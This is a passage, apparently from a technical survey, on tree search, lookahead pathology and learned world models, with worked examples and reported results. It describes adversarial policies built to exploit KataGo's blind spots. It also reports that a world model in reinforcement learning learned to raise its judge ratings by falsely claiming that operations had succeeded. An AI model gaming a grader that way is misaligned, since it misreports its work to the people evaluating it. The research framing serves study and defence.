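Programs can counter starvation by adding noise to the priors. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero took three quarters of each first-move prior from the network and a quarter from random noise. With 250 legal moves, the noise adds an average of 0.001 to each prior. That average increase raises the bonus after 10,000 visits from 0.015 to about 0.16 for a move with an original prior of 0.0001. In any one search, most of the noise falls on a few moves, so it helps more over thousands of training games than in a single decision. The noise also affects only the first move, so if a plan depends on three unlikely moves in a row, the second and third still rely on the network's priors.

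Adding noise at every level would solve this only with a very large number of simulations. If a simulation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying each of the three moves, it would follow the whole plan once in a billion attempts. The random detours that Czech and colleagues used in about 1% of simulations improved play in crazyhouse, but they can also miss such a plan.

### When more search makes the choice worse

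Searching more of the tree does not always help. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and others found artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Each final position in these games is a win or a loss independently of the others, so a position reveals little about its neighbours.

In such games, a deeper search can accumulate errors from its evaluator. Suppose the evaluator scores a lost position as a win 10% of the time. If a player has two moves and both lose, at least one will seem to win 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). With ten losing moves, this rises to 65%. The opponent's turns add errors in the other direction.

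*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work by Nau and colleagues on when this happens. The effect was strongest when each position had many possible moves, neighbouring positions had little similarity, and the evaluator gave few distinct scores. It appeared in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, but wasn't a widespread problem in real games.

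Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether UCT could suffer from it too. They designed a family of games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a lost position has only losing moves, while a player in a won position has one move that always keeps the win and others that each lose it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and at γ = 1, only one does. To compare these games with chess, they used deep searches by the Stockfish engine to estimate the critical rates of thousands of chess positions. About 40 to 50% had a rate above 0.9.

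They prove that at γ = 1, UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. Their proof sets the exploration constant so high that UCT fills in the tree level by level instead of following promising moves. When every position has two moves, their formulas give the following shares of positions that are wins for the first player.

| Moves ahead | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
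|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The gap in the share of wins between the two first moves halves with each level, while the number of positions doubles. The deepest level therefore counts most in the average, even though the first move affects it least. The average share of wins differs between the right move and the wrong one by 43 percentage points with three complete levels, but by only about one point with ten. When the difference is that small, the choice can depend on which positions the search happened to visit in the unfinished bottom level.

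For 10,000 simulations, the proof requires an exploration constant of about 233,000, far above any normal setting, but in experiments the problem appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, drew the evaluator's scores from the distribution of Stockfish's scores, and ran between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At γ = 1, more search reduced accuracy for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator they tried. At γ = 0.9, it reduced accuracy mainly with many moves and heavy exploration, and at γ = 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. Minimax search also got worse in these games when γ was 0.7 or higher.

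All the games in these tests had a constant critical rate, whereas chess has both critical and forgiving positions. The tests also did not show UCT getting worse in a real game. Still, they give a reason for caution about exploring more widely, since heavy exploration can help a move that the search has rarely tried but can also obscure the difference between a good move and a bad one. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how decisions change with the search budget before relying on a larger budget.

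### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

Researchers have found failures of search in a Go program far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo knows the exact rules and combines a trained network with tree search. The researchers trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise it placed stones or passed like any other player.

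The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A small amount of search mostly fixed this fault. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo ran 8 simulations per move, or visits. An improved adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits and 8% at 16.

Search helped KataGo much less against the second adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary draws KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

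| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary still won most of the 50 games played at that setting, though with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It is nevertheless a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server.

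Wang and colleagues tested whether more search could correct KataGo's mistakes. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072 visits. The researchers took five decisive positions from games it won against KataGo at 1 million visits, and found that KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

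A comparison of 25 games from each version helps explain the difference. The earlier adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, while the final version took an average of 8.4 moves against KataGo with 10 million visits. So the adversary's training had favoured traps whose results lay further ahead, beyond the part of the tree that KataGo searched well. The value network also contributed to the failure, because the search wouldn't have to follow the moves all the way to the capture if the network's evaluation reflected the danger to the ring.

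### Training on the failures

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first was a training scheme that alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the convolutional design was the reason KataGo misjudged large rings. The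 win rates below are for adversaries trained against each defence. These adversaries all used some form of the ring attack.

| Defended program | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
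| Vision transformer | not given | 78% at 65,536 |

Each row for KataGo has a different adversary, so the rising figures do not mean that it became easier to beat. They do show that training on known examples failed to remove the weakness. The training also left KataGo open to a different attack. One adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did less well against deeper search.

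The program that went through nine rounds beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but not the last one. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so extra search prevented most of these losses. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The original, undefended KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

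The vision transformer also lost games, so the convolutional design alone is unlikely to be the cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. They also mention a concurrent study by Wu and colleagues (2024), in which a network combining both designs was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

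Defending against one fixed attack took little computation in all these experiments, so Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. But finding enough different attacks is hard. In the nine-round scheme, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and every adversary used a variation of the same ring.

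## Where the agent's predictions come from

KataGo can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move because its developers gave it the rules of Go. Few tasks outside games come with complete rules. The van's operator has to estimate the travel times and the chance of a closed bridge, and nobody has written down how every web page responds to every click. For such tasks, people have to build a world model by hand or train one on examples.

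### Kinds of world model

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | How people build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or simulator | The full state and an action | The next state, or a random sample of it | Programmers write it |
| Internal-state model | Observations and actions | Numbers standing for the next state, often with a predicted reward | They train a network on recorded experience |
| Video model | Images and an action | Images of what follows | They train a network on video |
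| Language model | Text describing the situation, and an action | The next page, terminal output or reply | They prompt an existing model or train it further on recorded interactions |
| Generated program | The state as data, and an action | The next state, computed by running the program | A language model writes the code |

The rules of a board game are exact, but a simulator of the physical world is approximate because it depends on someone's estimates of weights, friction and so on. Learned models can cover tasks for which nobody could write a simulator, but they need examples to train on, and they become less reliable in situations unlike those examples.

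### MuZero's three functions

A model that predicts whole images or board positions spends much of its capacity on details that make no difference to the decision. MuZero avoids this by predicting in an internal state, a list of numbers that only the program itself uses. It has three trained functions:

1. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the latest board positions or video frames, into an internal state.
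2. The dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and returns the next internal state and the immediate reward.
3. The prediction function takes an internal state and returns a policy, which serves as the prior for the search, and a value, which estimates the future reward.

MuZero's search applies the representation function once, to the current position. Each time it adds a state to the tree, it uses the dynamics function to compute that state and the prediction function to evaluate it. The PUCT rule uses only priors, values and rewards, so MuZero doesn't need to generate an image of the future board, and it never does.

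To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a position from a recorded game, encoded it, and applied the dynamics function to the next five actions the player had taken. At each step they compared the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted policy with the share of visits the search had given to each action. They compared the predicted value with the final result in board games, and with the rewards of the next ten steps plus an estimate of the rest in Atari games. They then adjusted the representation, dynamics and prediction functions together to reduce these errors. The training does not require the internal state to resemble the board.

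MuZero also does not need most of the game's rules. It rules out illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, it could in principle explore illegal moves, but it learns to give them low prior probabilities because they never occur in its training games.

The disadvantage is that the model serves one objective. Suppose the van's model learned only to predict travel time. Its internal state might contain nothing about how steep the hill road is, and the model would need retraining if the operator later wanted to save fuel. A model that predicted the full state of the van could serve both objectives. People could also inspect its predictions, which is hard to do with MuZero's internal states.

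### Dreamer and V-JEPA 2

The Dreamer programs also predict in an internal state, but they use the predictions for training. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe the third version, DreamerV3, which repeats three steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store what happens.
2. Train the world model on the stored experience. It learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the task continues, and to reconstruct the image from the internal state.
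3. Start from stored situations, let the policy act inside the world model for 15 steps, and adjust the policy to earn more predicted reward. A second network estimates the rewards beyond the 15 steps.

DreamerV3 acts by following its policy, without any search. It is therefore a reactive agent whose planning happened during training. Unlike MuZero, it learns to reconstruct images, which gives the model something to learn from even when rewards are rare. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

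*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without practising in the real game. It learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and improved its policy only inside that model. In the real game, it then made an iron pickaxe in about 29% of attempts and found a diamond in about 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding one takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the policy had never been able to test any of them in the real game.

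Meta's V-JEPA 2 does its planning at the moment of decision. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the internal representation of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. They then trained a second network, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how that representation changes when a robot arm moves. A person gives the robot its goal as a photograph, and the planner works as follows:

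1. Encode the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. Sample hundreds of possible arm movements and predict the representation that would follow each one.
3. Score each movement by the distance between its predicted representation and that of the goal.
4. Sample again near the best movements, and repeat this for several rounds.
5. Carry out the best movement, take a new image and plan again.

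In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, robot arms using V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The planner was also given photographs of the intermediate stages, so people had already divided each task into steps. Planning each movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, a model that generates video, even though the planner tried only a tenth as many movements with Cosmos. Much of the difference arises because V-JEPA 2 doesn't have to generate images of the future it predicts.

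### Language models that predict text

Agents that work on websites or in terminals receive much of their information as text, so a language model can serve as their world model. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues distinguish models that predict the full next state from models that predict only the change.

Suppose an agent clicks "add to basket" on a shop page several thousand words long, and this only changes a counter from 0 to 1. A full-state model writes out the whole page again with the new counter, while a change-only model just writes "the basket now contains one item".

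A model can take its own prediction of the full state as the starting point for the next step. Predicting full states suits text games and program output, where each state is short. On web pages it is slow and wasteful, and much of the training goes into copying. The Qwen Team (2026) trained the full-state model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* without examples in which a delay left the screen unchanged. Those examples would have taught the model to repeat the old screen whatever the action was.

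Predicting only the change takes less computation and focuses training on the action's effects. However, a planner that looks several steps ahead must track the accumulated changes. Li and colleagues cite tests of a web agent called WebDreamer, in which short descriptions of changes worked about as well as full page formats for comparing actions one or two steps ahead, but got worse fastest as the number of steps increased. DynaWeb combines the two approaches. Its model predicts the change, and the system applies it to the old page to reconstruct the new one.

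### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program that works as the world model. For the van, such a program might store the van's location and the condition of the bridge, and return a new location and a travel time for each action. The language model writes the program once, and an ordinary computer then runs it. The same input always gives the same result unless the program deliberately includes randomness, and people can read, test and correct the code.

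Tree search needs fast, repeatable predictions. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn written descriptions of games into Python programs, then ran Monte Carlo tree search on those programs. The resulting player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games for the test, so those could not have been in the language model's training data.

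The approach works only where someone can state the rules precisely. Li and colleagues recommend code for games, software tools and interfaces with fixed behaviour, and language models for everyday situations and the many less common websites. Code can also be wrong. In Text2World, a benchmark they cite, language models write formal descriptions of what each action requires and changes. Even the strongest models scored only modestly on these two parts unless they could correct their errors over several rounds. A mistake in a description affects every plan that uses that action.

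### How accurate text models are

The survey reports about 99% accuracy for full-state prediction in structured text environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained this figure in *From Word to World*, where they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on tens of thousands of recorded interactions for each environment. They then gave the model the true history of a task and the next action, and it had to predict the next state and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly.

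The table compares this model with the best result from seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger models received three examples but no extra training.

| Environment | Best larger model | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
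| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching probably understates the model's accuracy where several wordings can describe the same state, as in TextWorld. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, however, the model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The 99% therefore measures how well the model applies the rules of a familiar environment when it knows the starting state. An agent planning in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have that description.

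*From Word to World* also tests the world model on whole tasks. An agent completes a task inside the world model, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. This consistency ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The main difficulty in WebShop was predicting search results, since the model has no access to the shop's catalogue. One agent's ratio there rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real search results.

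*R-WOM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three general language models from early 2025 or before, without training them as world models. The first test used 100 steps from web tasks. The models saw a page and an action, and had to choose which of two pages came next. The wrong option was the most similar page from the same task. The models chose correctly 77 to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

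In the second test, the models wrote a complete plan for each of 40 tasks on websites or desktop software, and another language model compared the plans with tutorials. Only 50 to 65% of the plans matched. When the models could read tutorials first, 85 to 95% matched. Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict single steps well but have trouble with long sequences of steps.

The two tests are hard to compare, though. Choosing between two pages is much easier than writing a procedure, and a plan can fail because the model doesn't know where a menu is, even if it can predict what the menu does. The tutorials also gave the models much of the material that the judge used to mark the plans. In a third test, which bears more directly on the horizon, agents simulated one to four steps before each action. Without tutorials, success stopped improving or fell beyond two steps, while with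 tutorials it peaked at about three.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* covers a wider range of environments. Its models predict the results of tool calls, web searches, terminal commands and software-engineering actions, as well as the next screen on Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained them in three stages, first on recorded interactions and specialist texts, then on examples with written-out reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to the real result.

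The test used 2,170 steps from tasks that leading AI agents had carried out in real environments. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and rated the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. File contents and calculation results had to match exactly, while details such as timestamps only had to be plausible.

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. These are average ratings, not percentages of correct predictions, and a lead of 0.4 points on the developer's own benchmark is weak evidence that the model predicts better. The effect of the training is clearer, because the same base model scored 54.7 without it. A smaller version improved from 47.7 to 56.4 with training. The best score for software engineering was 68.5, but for web search it was only 37.8. As in WebShop, the model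 can't use the rules of the environment to work out what a search will return.

During reinforcement learning, the model also learned to raise its ratings without predicting better, by adding claims to its predictions that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct. The team countered this with automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judge. Similar flaws could inflate any fidelity score that relies on a language model's judgement.

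### Why an accurate model can be a poor guide

A model that is usually right can still lead the planner to the wrong choice. Suppose one model of the van's bridge always predicts a 35-minute trip and another always predicts 47 minutes.

| Prediction for the bridge route | Days on which it is exactly right | Route the planner chooses | True mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 80% | Bridge | 47 min |
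| 47 minutes | 0% | Direct road | 38 min |

The second model never predicts any individual trip correctly, because crossing takes either 35 or 95 minutes. It still gives the correct average, which is all the planner needs to compare the routes. An accuracy score counts every correct prediction equally, even though a decision may depend on a few rare ones.

The same problem occurs with text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, altered shop pages in two ways. One version left out irrelevant products, so an agent could still buy the right one. The other left out only the product the agent was looking for, so the agent could not buy it. The second version still scored higher on a measure of shared words (0.96 against 0.80), because it kept more of the original text. A GPT-4o judge also scored it higher (0.82 against 0.47).

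Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, tested language models in 31 environments. The results depended mainly on how the models handled a few key steps, and the total number of steps was a weak guide to difficulty. A model that predicts 95 of 100 steps correctly may therefore be excellent or useless, depending on whether its five errors fall on key steps.

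Huang and colleagues propose a different standard, functional consistency. A predicted state meets it if the agent would choose each action with the same probability as in the real state. These probabilities are unavailable for many agents, so the researchers approximate the comparison by taking the next action from a recorded task and using a fixed language model to estimate how likely that action is after the real state and after the predicted one. The world model receives a higher reward when the two likelihoods are closer.

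They used this reward to retrain the WebShop model from *From Word to World*. Its exact-match accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 79.2%. To measure the effect on whole tasks, they ran agents on 200 shopping tasks. The weakest agent completed 29 of these in the real shop. When it worked in the original simulation and they replayed its actions in the real shop, it completed only 10 of those 29. With the retrained simulation, it completed 14.

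The consistency ratio does not reflect most of this problem. With the original simulation, the weakest agent's replays succeeded on 24 tasks, which gives a ratio of 24/29, or 0.83. But it had failed 14 of those 24 tasks in the real shop, so the simulation poorly predicted which tasks the agent could do.

The improvement from 10 tasks to 14 is weak evidence for the new training method. The researchers trained each version only once, and when they used two other language models to calculate the reward, the results were 10 and 11 tasks. GPT-5, a stronger agent, improved only from 73% to 74% of the tasks it could do in the real shop. When two agents used the simulations to look ahead before acting, they completed one to three more tasks out of 200 with the retrained version than with the original.

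The TextWorld results were clearer for weak agents. A very small language model solved none of 200 tasks in the real game but appeared to solve 85 in the original simulation, which had probably left out obstacles or reported success too readily. Retraining the simulation reduced these false successes to 19.

### What a planner needs its model to get right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define this precisely in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. As in sparse sampling, the planner adds the discounted value of the next state to the immediate reward. For a policy π and a value function v, a model gives state s the value

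average of [ r + γ·v(s′) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and the average covers the policy's choice of action and the possible results. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this average is the same for every combination of policy, value function and state. A planner that uses only those averages will make the same decisions with either model, however different their other predictions are.

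The model that always predicts 47 minutes is equivalent to the true one in this sense, as long as the operator cares about mean time and the van can't find out about the bridge in advance. MuZero applies a similar idea by training its model on rewards, values and policies and ignoring the rest of the state.

Equivalence can disappear when the task changes. Suppose the operator puts up a sign at the junction that shows whether the bridge is open. The van can then take the bridge when it is open and the hill road when it is closed, which takes 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 40 = 36 minutes on average and is faster than the direct road. A planner whose model predicts 47 minutes for every crossing will never find this plan. The planner also fails if the operator starts counting parcels that arrive within 36 minutes, because it predicts that none will arrive in time by the bridge, when 80% do.

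Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow. If a model has to work for every policy and every value function, it must have the true average rewards and the true probabilities of each next state. A designer can therefore leave details out of a model only by deciding in advance what goals the agent will have and what it will be able to do. Functional consistency is similarly limited because it depends on the agent. If an agent ignores a warning on a page, a model that omits the warning passes the test, even though a more careful agent would need the warning.

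### Testing models inside the planning loop

Instead of choosing a measure of accuracy, researchers can connect the model to an agent and count how many tasks the agent completes. This is a closed-loop test, because the agent's actions determine what it observes next. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video models this way. The agent follows the usual planning loop, and the model generates images of what the agent would see under each plan.

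In one of the four tasks, the agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from a difficult angle. A language model that could interpret images got 50.3% right on its own and 64.8% with the best video model, which also reduced the average number of steps from 6.2 to 4.1. Better planning explains only part of this gain, because the agent could also use the generated images as extra views of the object when answering.

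Navigation is a purer test because the agent used the model only to choose its route. In each of 144 trials, the agent had to find the place where someone had taken a photograph.

| Agent and world model | Size of world model | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Image-reading language model alone | none | 51 (35.4%) |
| with Hunyuan | 13 billion parameters | 52 (36.1%) |
| with SVD | 1.5 billion | 58 (40.3%) |
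| Simple hand-written rules alone | none | 3 (2.1%) |
| with SVD, further trained | 1.5 billion | 30 (20.8%) |
| with Wan2.1, further trained | 14 billion | 33 (22.9%) |

Simulation helped the rule-based agent a lot, but the stronger agent's gain of one to seven trials could easily be due to chance. A larger model did not help much in either case. The further training used recordings that paired actions with the views that followed. Zhang and colleagues found that adding such data improved results more than switching to a better video generator.

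They also conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality, which does not guarantee success on its own. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) defines controllability as how closely the predicted views match the real ones for the same sequence of actions. If an agent plans to turn left, a blurred video of the corridor on the left is better than a beautiful video of the one on the right. However, the paper's formula still measures the match by visual similarity, so it could miss a small but important object, just as word overlap misses a product.

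Other papers also suggest that better visual quality doesn't necessarily make a video model more useful for control. *WorldArena* (2026) found that the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores, but their lead was much smaller on measures related to robot tasks. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, calls visual plausibility "only a weak proxy for control utility". *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites the World-in-World results as a reason to doubt that models with better video scores are better simulators.

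A closed-loop test can also show whether a model predicts how well a robot's policy will perform. *ProWorld* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95 for its own model, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two others. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can rank policies well. Its simulated success rates are less reliable. According to the fitted line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would still succeed in about 11% of simulated attempts, down from 18% before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data.

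## What happens when the predictions are wrong

Every learned world model gets some predictions wrong, and this can harm an agent in two ways. First, errors can accumulate over a long rollout until its later steps describe situations the agent will never reach, even when the agent is simulating only one plan. The second is model exploitation, in which the planner compares many plans and prefers one because the model mispredicts its outcome.

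### How errors accumulate

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step rollout contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps without error | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult situations, more rollouts contain no errors. In the extreme case, a model with 99% accuracy per step could be wrong at every step of 1% of rollouts and right at every step of the rest.

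The calculation also leaves out what happens after the first error. Many accuracy tests give the model the true history before each prediction, but in a rollout each prediction builds on the model's earlier ones, including their errors. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in simulated robots. A robot's limbs have fixed lengths, so the training data contain only physically possible positions. A long rollout inevitably drifts into impossible ones, where the network's predictions are essentially random. One remedy is to add noise to the training inputs, which teaches the network to return to possible positions. Some of the paper's models could not solve a task without this noise, but too much of it made the results much worse.

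The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) bounds how much prediction errors can change the total reward. If two models give similar probabilities for the next state, for every state and action, then any policy earns a similar total reward in both. The possible difference grows with the horizon.

To put this in symbols, let J_T(π) be the average discounted reward of policy π when model T determines what happens. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two models, T and T′, give to any set of next states, over all states and actions. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount, so a discount of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024:

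|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

This resembles the calculation for the 50-step rollout. Any policy can earn at most h, a reward of 1 at every step. If the prediction goes wrong with probability δ at each step, the policy earns at most h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) on average before the first error. The bound B is h minus this amount, as if the agent lost every reward after the first error.

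With δ = 0.01, the possible error B is 0.83 (8% of the maximum reward) for an effective horizon of 10, and 49.7 (50% of the maximum) for an effective horizon of 100. Making the horizon ten times as long raises the possible error sixty-fold.

The lemma covers every policy, including the one the planner chooses. The model's estimate may be up to B too high for that policy and up to B too low for the best one, so the chosen policy can be at most 2B worse than the best one.

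### How a planner exploits an error

In the earlier delivery problem, the planner sent the van over the bridge because its model put the chance of closure at 2% instead of 20%. The operator might get such a low estimate from the records of a dry summer. Little error can accumulate in a two-step rollout, so the damage comes from the planner's choice of route.

| Estimated chance of closure | Predicted time by the bridge | Route chosen | True mean time |
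|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47.0 min | Direct road | 38 min |
| 6% | 38.6 min | Direct road | 38 min |
| 4% | 37.4 min | Bridge | 47 min |
| 2% | 36.2 min | Bridge | 47 min |

The ranking reverses at 5%, so an estimate of 6% does no harm even though it is far from the true value. An estimate of 4% is only slightly less accurate, but it adds nine minutes to each trip.

Errors in the other direction waste less time here but can last longer. If the bridge is closed on 2% of days but the model's estimate is 20%, the van takes the direct road and loses 1.8 minutes a trip. Because it never crosses the bridge, it never collects the observations that would correct the estimate. A van that relies on the bridge too much runs into a closure on one trip in five, so its operator soon has reason to change the model.

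### Why some rankings are always reversed

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by reversed rankings. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real environment and T′ is the agent's model, this means π is better in reality but the model ranks π′ higher. The van's model with a closure rate of 2% meets the definition because it ranks the direct road and the bridge in the wrong order.

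The model with a rate of 6% also meets the definition, although its planner chooses the right route. The model predicts 38.6 minutes for the bridge and 40 for the hill road, but the hill road is actually seven minutes faster. The definition requires only that the set contain a reversed pair, even if the planner would choose neither policy.

With an estimate of 15%, the model predicts 44 minutes for the bridge and puts all three routes in the right order. But it can still misrank a policy that chooses between routes at random. A policy that takes the direct road on 75% of days and the bridge on 25% has a true mean of 0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 47 = 40.25 minutes, slightly slower than the hill road. The model predicts 0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 44 = 39.5 minutes, slightly faster than the hill road. For any estimate other than 20%, the model puts some mixture of this kind and the hill road in the wrong order.

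The paper proves that this holds for any set of policies that contains some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. In each model, one direction of change raises the policy's value fastest. If the two models' directions differ at any policy, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, which creates a reversed pair. If the directions agree at every policy in a region, the two models must rank all policies identically, even outside that region, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere.

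The result still applies when an agent considers only good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't cover finite sets, such as the van's three routes, and the paper leaves open when exploitation can be avoided in them. The paper also shows that any reversal caused by a wrong model could be caused by a wrong score in a perfect model.

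The theorem does not give the size of the reversals. In the example with a 15% estimate, the mixed policy is only a quarter of a minute slower than the hill road, and a planner would choose the direct road over both.

### The safe horizon

To leave out trivial reversals, the paper adds a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each sees a difference of more than ε between them. For rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

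H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The formula follows from the simulation lemma. In a reversal larger than ε, the differences between the models' values for π and π′ must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one difference exceeds ε. The lemma rules this out if B is at most ε, and solving B = ε for h gives H.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. With δ = 0.0001, H = (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101. A model that is a hundred times as accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long. The paper connects this with Jiang and colleagues' (2015) finding that a planner should use a shorter horizon when it has little data for its model.

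δ is the largest error for any state and action, including those nobody has tested, so a model with 99% average accuracy usually has a δ above 0.01. In a deterministic environment, a model that confidently predicts one wrong next state has δ = 1, even if it is right about everything else. H is then 1 + ε, or two steps when ε = 1. Few learned models are likely to have a useful guarantee by this standard.

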